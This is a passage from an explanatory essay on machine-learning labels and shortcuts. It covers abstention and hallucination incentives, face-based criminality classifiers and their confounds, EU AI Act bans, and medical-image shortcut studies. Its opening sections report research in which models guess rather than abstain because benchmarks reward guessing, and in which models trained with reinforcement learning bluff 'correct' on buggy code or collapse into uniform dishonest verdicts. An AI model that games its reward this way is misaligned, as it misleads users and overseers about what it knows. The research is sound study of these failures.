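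Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

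*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the same method raised every model's score.

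The experiment only prompted finished models, so it does not show that new scoring rules would change how companies train them. The theory also defines errors using only the prompt and response. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones but means landlines, and they leave such hidden context to future work. The lock question also depends on hidden context, so the theory does not cover it.

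### Checking a reward before training

Training may fail to produce selective abstention even when the reward makes it the best policy in theory. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO sample several responses to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for errors can cause too much abstention early on. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all of them score the same and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its analysis "the dynamical caveat" to the proposal for error penalties. *TIAR* (2026) argues against these fixed rewards because they set the confidence threshold at 50% regardless of question difficulty. It instead bases the reward for abstaining on the model's success on each question, from 1 if every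 attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) gives a calculation that a developer can do before training. In one of the paper's tasks, a model judges whether a short program is correct. It can call the program buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which a checker can confirm, or call the program correct, which no set of tests can prove. The model gets a reward of b for any verdict of "correct" and r for "buggy" with a working counterexample. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always gets b. An honest attempt gets r with probability p, or pr on average, and the developer can measure p by sampling the model beforehand. The basic prediction is that the model will stay honest if pr/b is above 1.

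The table shows one code model with 3 billion parameters after 100 training steps, with b at 0.3 and p at 0.735.

| r | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model first stopped reporting bugs, then began to report them again. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this dip to the correct programs in the training set, because learning to call those "correct" also pushes the model towards calling buggy programs "correct". Their fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the relative strength of this push and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The push fades as the model's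 verdicts on the correct programs settle. At a ratio of 3, the influence runs from buggy programs to correct ones instead, and the model calls many correct programs buggy.

The researchers tested the basic prediction in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant cases. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the models became better at finding valid answers during training. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random with probability p. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed, although the average reward was the same at the start.

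The collapsed models retained the relevant information. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity on the logic puzzles. In the collapsed versions, the classifier correctly ranked a random pair of puzzles with different answers 92–99% of the time. A model's uniform answers are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information to answer differently.

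The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted no more than 200 steps, and most of the measured thresholds come from single runs. The calculation also requires some way to verify honest answers. For the lock question, a developer cannot measure a success rate without outside evidence about the senders.

### Abstaining on known answers and forgetting them

The school mathematics experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov raises a difficulty for the blind-guess account. Their model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly when it attempted them. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. At a quarter of this break-even penalty, the trained models abstained on 1–3% of new problems. At four times the break-even penalty, they abstained on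 at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Abstaining gained nothing on those problems, so a default that applied only to unfamiliar questions should not have affected them.

Familiarity still had some effect at a milder penalty, 1.25 times the break-even value. With that penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. On MMLU, they classed a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, so the unfamiliar group included many questions the model partly knew.

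With longer training, a model may eventually memorise the unfamiliar answers instead of guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models may learn new facts more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge. Once learned, the new facts may make a model hallucinate more about things it previously knew. A fallback for unfamiliar questions does not explain these errors, because they occur on questions the model could previously answer.

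*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a different mechanism, in which a newly learned answer becomes more likely even in irrelevant contexts. It also notes that earlier studies mostly mixed several types of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to tell which type caused the errors. Some developers avoid the problem by fine-tuning only on facts the pretrained model already knows. Training then no longer pushes the model to memorise new answers, but it also lacks the unfamiliar examples that Kang and colleagues used to teach a model to say "I don't know".

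## Criminality from photographs of faces

The letter-case shortcut was a made-up example, but researchers have published classifiers meant to recognise criminals from photographs of faces, and they trained them on data with the same structure. In the nineteenth century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and argued that criminals are born that way and can be recognised by their jaw, forehead and ears. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) write in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that later scholars discredited his research because it had no valid control groups, meaning comparable people who were not criminals. The recent studies also had flawed comparison groups.

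### Two reports of high accuracy

In November 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang posted a study of 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or visible scars. After a public outcry, they reissued the study with a reply to its critics as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016). They used an automated program to gather 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the web. Of the 730 photographs labelled criminal, 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to grey and evened out the brightness.

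"Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images" reports tests of four kinds of classifier on photographs held back from training. The best, a neural network designed for images, was right 89.51% of the time, compared with about 61% for labelling everyone a non-criminal. On average, the faces labelled criminal had a more curved upper lip, inner corners of the eyes slightly closer together, and a narrower angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

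Wu and Zhang reasoned that if faces reflect character at all, criminals and non-criminals "should be among the easiest to differentiate". They expected their classifiers to do poorly, which would refute the belief that faces reflect character. When the classifiers did well, Wu and Zhang took this as evidence for the belief. That conclusion assumes that nothing except the men's characters distinguished the two sets of photographs. They also argued that a computer, unlike a human judge, has no prejudice.

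A second study reported 97% accuracy in 2020. Its networks were trained on 5,000 police mugshots from an archive of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 5,000 faces from five research collections, used to represent non-criminals. Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using people's biometric data. They gave no scientific reason, so the retraction does not show whether the result was sound.

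Hashemi and Hall had checked for one source of bias, the sex of the people pictured. Women made up 25% of the non-criminal pictures but 4% of the mugshots, so a network could have gained accuracy by recognising sex. They retrained on men alone and got almost the same result. They also acknowledged that the two sets of pictures came from different sources, and warned against assuming that the accuracy would carry over to other photographs. But they thought such differences might have contributed only slightly to the accuracy.

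### Wu and Zhang's replies to their critics

Critics suspected that a network trained on fewer than 2,000 photographs had memorised them. Wu and Zhang replied by citing a test from their original paper, in which they had assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on photographs held back from training fell to 48%, about chance. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two groups could explain the much higher accuracy with the real labels.

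The test is good evidence against memorisation, but it cannot detect an artifact of how the photographs were collected. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the face and the source of each photograph. If the developer in the lock example shuffled "harmful" and "harmless" across the two forums, accuracy would also drop to about 50%, even though the original model had used only letter case.

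Wu and Zhang could have run a more informative test on the same photographs by training a classifier to separate the wanted notices from the pictures supplied by the city police. Both sets were labeled "criminal", so success would have suggested that a classifier can detect a picture's source. They did run a test within the criminal group, but they split the group at random rather than by source.

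The researchers controlled more carefully for differences between cameras. They added random noise to the photographs to mask any faint pattern left by a particular camera. At the highest noise level, the network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the eye corners lost between two and six percentage points. Camera traces therefore probably do not explain the whole result. But the position of a mouth corner depends on expression as well as face shape.

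*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from Calling Bullshit, a course on misleading claims, favours smiling as the explanation. A smile spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three facial measurements. Most of the non-criminals' pictures presumably came from professional web pages, where people want to make a good impression. The critics had only six sample photographs and some computer-generated composites, but in these they thought the non-criminals were smiling faintly and the criminals frowning.

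Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. This is a weak defence, because how relaxed someone looks also depends on the occasion. They said that organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the non-criminals' portraits for their websites, while the criminals' portraits were government identity photographs. They had not controlled for slight differences in expression. They also could not control for social class, and they expected accuracy to drop if they did.

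They also accused the press of ignoring the base rate. Taking 0.36% as China's crime rate, and using the network's rates of correct and false alarms, they calculated the chance that a man it flags is a criminal:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

The arithmetic is right, but it corrects only for the rarity of criminals, like the first correction to the forum data. It assumes the 89% and 7% would hold for men in general. If the network was responding to the difference between a police portrait and a company portrait, flagging a man photographed in the street would leave his chance of being a criminal at 0.36%. Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method.

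### Differences that matched the label perfectly

Bowyer and colleagues could be more specific about what a network might have used to get the 97% result. From the published descriptions of the data, they listed several differences between the pictures that had nothing to do with faces and coincided with the label in every picture.

| | Pictures labelled criminal | Pictures labelled non-criminal |
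|---|---|---|
| Archive | One NIST mugshot database | Five other collections |
| Subject in front of the camera | A printed photograph | A live person |
| Camera | One model for all pictures | Various |
| File format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPEG, which discards some |
| Original colour | Grey | Colour, converted to grey later |

Any one of these differences would let a network score 100% if it left a detectable trace in the pixels. Cropping the pictures to the face does not remove such traces, since they run through the whole image. Retraining on men alone does not help either, because the men's pictures differed in all the same ways. Bowyer and colleagues make the same objection to Wu and Zhang's data, where the pictures with one label came from the police and those with the other came from the web. The evidence for the objection is less detailed in that case, and Wu and Zhang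 had processed their pictures to remove some of these traces.

Bowyer and colleagues built a simple classifier to show that it could predict the label "criminal" with little information about crime. They labelled 1,721 frontal faces from the NIST mugshots as criminal and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web, as non-criminal. They represented each picture only by the directions of the edges between light and dark in small patches. After training on 60% of the pictures, the classifier labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly.

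They then gave the classifier 689 frontal faces from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicted criminals. It classified 63% of them as criminal, grouping them with the mugshots, although its error rate on the first two collections was about 4%. The classifier had to assign every face to one of its two classes, even when the face came from neither of the original sources.

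The demonstration proves that a classifier can score well on held-back pictures from the same two sources without having learned anything about criminality. It does not prove which differences the 97% network relied on. The people in the two collections might also have differed in age or expression, so even the simple classifier may have used some features of the faces. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found a criminal face, and neither group of researchers reported how often its classifier labeled people from a third source as criminal. Wu and Zhang photographed ten male students four times each in different surroundings and ran the pictures through their classifiers, but they reported only that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, not how many of the students the classifiers labeled as criminal.

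Human judges can make the same mistake. Bowyer and colleagues describe an earlier study at Cornell University in which volunteers could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals. The researchers mixed police mugshots with photographs of students on campus, so the volunteers only had to notice which pictures looked like mugshots.

Research on recognising relatives had a similar problem. KinFaceW-II is a dataset for testing whether a program can tell that two faces belong to a parent and child. Its makers cropped both faces in every true pair from the same photograph, so the two shared lighting and colour. Another group, whose work Bowyer and colleagues summarise, compared only the colours of the two pictures. This beat several published methods for recognising kinship, and the group recommended that researchers stop using the dataset.

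As one of several checks for such artifacts, Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. They also suggest more convincing designs. A researcher could collect photographs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or take a group photograph, say of a sports team, and crop out the faces of someone with a record and the most similar-looking person without one. An independent body should keep the test pictures secret and limit the number of attempts, since researchers can otherwise adjust a method until it happens to do well.

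The two designs would test different ideas. Identical twins share their genes, so a classifier that told them apart would be using a difference acquired during life. If it failed, that would not count against Lombroso's claim about inborn features, because both twins would have those features. People paired from a group photograph can differ in inborn features, but the camera, the light and the occasion are the same for both.

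### Arrest and conviction as labels

Even if all the photographs were taken under the same conditions, the label would still record what police and courts did rather than what the person did. This problem is clearest in the Cornell mugshots and the NIST archive, because police in the United States take mugshots at arrest, before any court has decided whether the person committed a crime. Bowyer and colleagues searched the NIST archive's README file for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them.

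Wu and Zhang described everyone in their criminal group as convicted, although the police had published 330 of the photographs as pictures of wanted suspects. Their breakdown by type of crime lists 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, a total of 771, but the group contained only 730 men.

A conviction is better evidence than an arrest, but it is still a proxy for guilt. About 95% of US convictions follow a guilty plea, and innocent people sometimes plead guilty. Bowyer and colleagues cite a report that 15% of people later cleared of a crime had pleaded guilty to it, and that the share was 66% for drug crimes. Errors occur in the other direction too, because nobody can verify that everyone in the non-criminal group has always obeyed the law.

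Some of these errors depend on who gets caught. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that arrest records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as offending. It also shows why more data of the same kind cannot separate these influences. If two explanations predict exactly the same records, we cannot tell from those records alone which is correct.

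Suppose police arrest 60 of 1,000 men with narrow faces and 20 of 1,000 men with broad faces, and everyone arrested is guilty. Perhaps 120 of the narrow-faced men and 40 of the broad-faced men committed crimes, and the police caught half of each group. Or perhaps 100 men in each group committed crimes, but the police caught 60% of the narrow-faced offenders and only 20% of the others because they watched narrow-faced men more closely. The arrest records are the same in both cases, so a classifier trained on them would be the same too, even though in the second case the difference in its scores between the two groups reflects policing.

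A defendant's face can also influence the verdict. Calling Bullshit cites research, mostly on US courts, in which juries convicted unattractive defendants more often than attractive ones. Chinese courts work differently, but their judges may have similar biases. Wu and Zhang showed composites of the two groups to 50 Chinese students without revealing which was which, and the students' ideas of who looked criminal broadly agreed with the labels. Wu and Zhang took this as support for the composites, but it could also mean that the students share a stereotype of what a criminal looks like, which witnesses, police officers and judges may hold too.

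Such a bias makes the label easier to predict from a photograph but a less accurate record of offending. Removing differences between photo sources would not remove the bias. Bowyer and colleagues mention a later Cornell study that took all its photographs from the same source. People guessed who had been convicted slightly better than chance, but the researchers concluded that context outside the face probably drove many of their decisions. A small effect like this would be expected if looks have some influence on verdicts, but also if looks are weakly linked to offending.

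*When Machine Learning is Facially Invalid*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that prison can age people, change their usual expression or leave them with a broken nose. It compares predicting criminality from such signs to inferring a broken bone from a cast. This objection applies to pictures taken after a prison term, but it has less force against Wu and Zhang's ordinary identity portraits, some of which may predate any arrest. The column also warns that if police use a classifier to decide whom to watch, they will catch more offenders who resemble its training pictures, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This second warning applies to both studies.

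Wu and Zhang conceded that treating conviction as the truth was "a serious oversight". They maintained that trained experts could produce labels that do not depend on the appearance of the accused, and that machine learning could even help detect human prejudice. Careful experts might remove some errors from verdicts, but they could not label crimes that nobody reported.

### Five photographs from one life

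Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no dataset could make the project work. They imagine five photographs of the same person. Photograph A was taken before the person ever thought of breaking the law, and B when they had thought of a perfect crime and intended to commit it. C was taken after the crime but before they were caught, D during their sentence, and E after their release. A developer has to decide which photographs to label criminal, and each choice implies a belief about faces.

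| Photographs labelled criminal | What the developer has to believe |
|---|---|
| A to E | The face showed from the start that the person would commit a crime |
| B to E | Forming the intention changed the face |
| C to E | Committing the crime changed the face |
| D and E | The conviction changed the face |

The last choice also raises the question of whether release changes the face back. Bowyer and colleagues regard the first belief as Lombroso's discredited theory and know of nobody who defends the others. A legislature can also change who counts as a criminal without changing anyone's face. US states made marital rape a crime at various times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, and many have legalised uses of marijuana that federal law still forbids.

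They conclude that attempts to read criminality from a face are "necessarily doomed to fail". The thought experiment does show that a face cannot determine the label. Photographs B and C might be taken a day apart and look the same, even though the person committed a crime in between. In the terms used for the lock question, the person's intentions and past actions are hidden variables.

The example of the five photographs does not show that the label is unpredictable. Prediction requires only a correlation, and a developer can look for one without believing that crime changes faces or that faces cause crime. "Convicted at some point in life" is a coherent label for all five photographs, and a model could predict it a little better than chance in the general population by recognising age and sex. Bowyer and colleagues themselves mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can affect facial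 features and behaviour, but add that the vast majority of criminals don't have them. Whether a face carries further information about convictions is therefore an empirical question. Researchers have also reported predicting other traits from faces, including some that had seemed just as implausible.

The evidence of confounding is narrower than the thought experiment but stronger. It removes the reason to believe the two published results, whatever faces can reveal in principle, but it does not rule out a weak correlation in better data. The thought experiment is more useful against the claim that a program with enough photographs could identify individual criminals with high accuracy. A photograph leaves out too much of what makes someone a criminal, including what the law counts as a crime.

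### Crime prediction and emotion recognition in EU law

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act forbids anyone to market, deploy or use an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The ban probably covers risk scores computed only from a photograph.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as limited in scope. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban also excludes systems that do not profile individuals. *Recital 42*, a passage in the Act's preamble, gives two examples: using suspicious transactions to detect financial fraud by companies, and using known trafficking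 routes to predict where smugglers will hide drugs.

The ban applies whether or not the predictions are accurate. Recital 42 bases it on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The column in *Communications of the ACM* had similarly argued that even a face-based system that was always right would conflict with the rule of law, because the police must give a suspect a plausible explanation for investigating them, and a statistical score is not an explanation.

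The Act gives more weight to scientific validity in its treatment of emotion recognition. As Mukundan and colleagues explain, Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble refers to the scientific limitations of such systems. Bowyer and colleagues, by contrast, had listed emotion recognition among the uses of face analysis with sound foundations, arguing that known arrangements of facial features correspond to particular emotions.

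Both bans are in force as of December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 February 2025 as the date they began to apply and 2 August 2025 as the date for the Act's chapter on penalties. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the earlier bans.

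They did postpone the rules for systems that the Act permits but treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition as high-risk where the ban does not apply. A shop that analyses its customers' faces for emotion will have to meet those rules from 2 December 2027.

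## Labels that proved predictable against expectation

Neural networks have predicted, with high accuracy, labels that experts thought images could not reveal. They predicted a person's sex from images of the retina, even though ophthalmologists had looked at retinas since the 1850s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. They also predicted a patient's race from X-rays, although radiologists widely believed that X-rays do not show it. Bowyer and colleagues made a similar judgement when they argued that no photograph could reveal a criminal.

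Photographs of different people always differ, unlike the thousand identical questions about the lock. When people claim that a label can't be predicted from a photograph, they usually rely on what they can see in it, but a network may detect something they can't.

Most of the studies below report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the label higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

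### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on patients held back from training in each source.

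This design avoids the main fault of the mugshot studies. Both sources included men and women, so a network could not score 0.97 within either source by recognising where a picture came from. The networks predicted body mass index poorly, with an average error of 3.29 points, little better than the 3.62 from guessing the average value for everyone.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on UK Biobank photographs to predict sex, then tested it on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The model was right for 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others.

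Finding out what the networks used has been harder. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained their own network, which predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy, and used it to test a biological explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes and each of their cells switches one off, which might leave a pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so a network that relied on this pattern should have classified them as male. Their network classified 33 of 36 as female, and the researchers dropped the idea.

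They then covered small parts of the pictures to see where this changed the network's answer. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mattered most, and they found that the angles between blood vessels there differed by sex. People can learn to use this clue, but not very well. After a tutorial and 50 practice pictures, 210 people averaged 54% on an online quiz.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, guarded more carefully against chance findings. They used a trained network only to suggest differences, then measured 14 properties of the retina in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes, and five of those still differed in another 400 photographs. Men had more branching vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The differences were small, and the gap in the number of vessel branches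 shrank from 1.07 standard deviations in the first set to 0.27 in the second.

These known features do not account for the networks' full performance. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) identify sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40 by combining 42 measurements of vessels, optic disc and colour. They write that the features behind the best networks' predictions "remain elusive". Heat maps of the regions a network relies on are not enough to identify these features, because a model may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature, as *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye.

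The retinal research provides very strong evidence that networks can predict a person's sex from new photographs that come from the same sources as the training photographs. They can also do it with photographs from another hospital, though less accurately. Researchers know some of the features that differ between men and women, but not everything the networks use.

### Race from X-rays and scans

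Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested for the effect of the source much more thoroughly. Their label was patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays and tested each network on the other two collections as well as its own. AUCs on the other collections ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

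The researchers then considered whether the networks were simply inferring race from body size, or from diseases that are more common in some groups. If so, body size or disease alone should predict race fairly well.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
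| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

Networks also recognised race in X-rays with no diagnosed abnormality, and when they were trained on data from a single hospital or machine. One ninth of the image was usually enough. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the networks still performed well.

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a feature that explained the result. Their controls make it unlikely that any single recorded variable was responsible, but an X-ray shows far more about someone's build than body mass index does. They accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible. One of their checks gives this some support, since the AUC was 0.75 after training on data with the same mix of diseases in each group.

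Heart ultrasound gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos from Stanford and tested it at a Los Angeles hospital. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. When they changed the mix of patients so that each racial group had equal shares of men and women, the network predicted race poorly. As they made the White group more male and the other group more female, the AUC for race rose towards the AUC for sex. Across these experiments and similar ones with age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

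In these experiments, sex and age served as proxies for race, as letter case did for harm in the forum data. Duffy and colleagues do not claim that this explains the chest X-ray results, and the two kinds of image may well contain different information.

### Beer and refried beans from knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks on knee X-rays to predict labels that they thought should not be predictable. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks predicted who avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) and who avoided beer (AUC 0.73).

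The researchers looked for other information in the X-rays that could lead to these answers. ZME Science reports that networks could identify the clinic that took an X-ray with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also predict the manufacturer of the machine and the year of the X-ray. An earlier paper from the same team, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), had found that patients and their outcomes varied considerably between clinics. If people in one city eat more refried beans, a network can better predict who eats them by recognising that city's X-ray machine.

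New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) presents differences in clinic, equipment and patient mix as the established explanation for the predictions. The researchers were more careful, writing that a network may learn a variable without using it for another task, and that their result "merely establishes potential". They also tried to remove the differences between clinics and machines, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* says these attempts were only marginally successful because the networks found other patterns. The evidence for this explanation is therefore strong but indirect.

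Some of the possible routes would also work at more hospitals than others. A network that relies on recognising a clinic's X-ray machine will fail at a clinic that wasn't in its training data. But a knee X-ray shows the patient's sex, and men in many countries drink more beer than women, so a network that predicts beer drinking from sex could do better than chance at almost any hospital. It still couldn't tell which men drink beer. In this sense a knee X-ray probably does contain some information about beer drinking, though not what a doctor would call a sign of drinking.

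Testing at another clinic in the same project may not distinguish these routes. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews models that mostly used the same X-rays. Five of the studies it covers counted a held-out clinic as an external test, although all the clinics followed the same procedures. Models tested on separate data consistently scored lower.

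### Matching patients to trace a prediction

A more direct way to find what a prediction relies on is to compare patients who are alike in everything except the label. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) did this for hip fractures, which radiologists can often see on an X-ray. A network trained on 17,587 X-rays detected the fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on personal traits, and to 0.52, about chance, when the test set also matched them on how the hospital took the X-ray. The network had learned which patients and machines went with fractures.

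Matching does not always give such a simple answer, because a personal trait and a disease can change an image in the same way. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, removed information about age and sex from the internal features of six medical image models, and disease predictions got worse for all six. The models may have treated old eyes as diseased, or removing the signs of age may also have removed some signs of disease.

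To separate these explanations, Sharma retrained the disease classifiers on pairs of sick and healthy people of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex could no longer help with the diagnosis, and removing them made no detectable difference to performance. The original drops in performance therefore came from using age and sex as shortcuts. In the smallest dataset, with only 79 pairs, the classifiers still detected glaucoma with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had also learned real signs of the disease.

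### Sexual orientation and political views from faces

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of more than 35,000 pictures from an American dating site, labelled by the sex of the partner each person was looking for. Given a picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their model picked out the gay man 81% of the time. It was right 71% of the time for pairs of women. People who judged the same kind of pairs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face, but no one has settled how much of the signal in such photographs comes from the face itself.

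Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the pictures showed people's choices as well as their anatomy. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they reported wearing make-up, glasses or facial hair. They also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the jaw look larger, while straight women prefer an angle from above. A model could use these differences without detecting any difference in bone structure.

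Wang and Kosinski had acknowledged that grooming contributed, but noted that the outline of the face alone was also predictive. A 2019 replication by John Leuner partly supported both sides. On 20,910 new dating pictures, his network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women. Its predictions held up when he changed a person's glasses, make-up, facial hair or head angle, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred pictures, with little left besides colour and brightness, still reached 63% and 72%. Much of the accuracy therefore does not require detailed facial anatomy, and Leuner left open how much came from anatomy rather than lifestyle and presentation.

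Kosinski reported in 2021 that a model using profile pictures of about a million people could pick out the conservative in 72% of liberal-conservative pairs. When both people were the same age, sex and ethnicity, it was right 69% of the time. The model also worked when he trained it on one website and tested it on another, so a quirk of one site is an unlikely explanation. But people may present themselves in similar ways on both sites, so standardised photographs offer a better test.

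In 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, hair pulled back and no jewellery or make-up. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, a model's predictions of the people's political views from these photographs still correlated with their actual views at 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human judges did about as well, at 0.21. The model's correlation was about 0.13 on ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians from three countries.

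A small signal therefore seems to remain after controlling for pose and grooming. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means ranking two random people correctly by political orientation about 57% of the time. The earlier 72% is not directly comparable because it came from pairs of declared liberals and conservatives and from a much larger training set. Guesses about social class similarly become less accurate when the photographs are standardised, falling from about 57% correct to 51.5%.

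In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to the wider belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". They attribute this belief partly to "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complex construct to fit data that represent it poorly. The dating-site label illustrates this risk because it records whom someone was looking for on one website and has no category for bisexual people. The laboratory study used a more careful label, a political questionnaire, but a correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation in answers unexplained.

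## Annotators who infer a writer's state of mind

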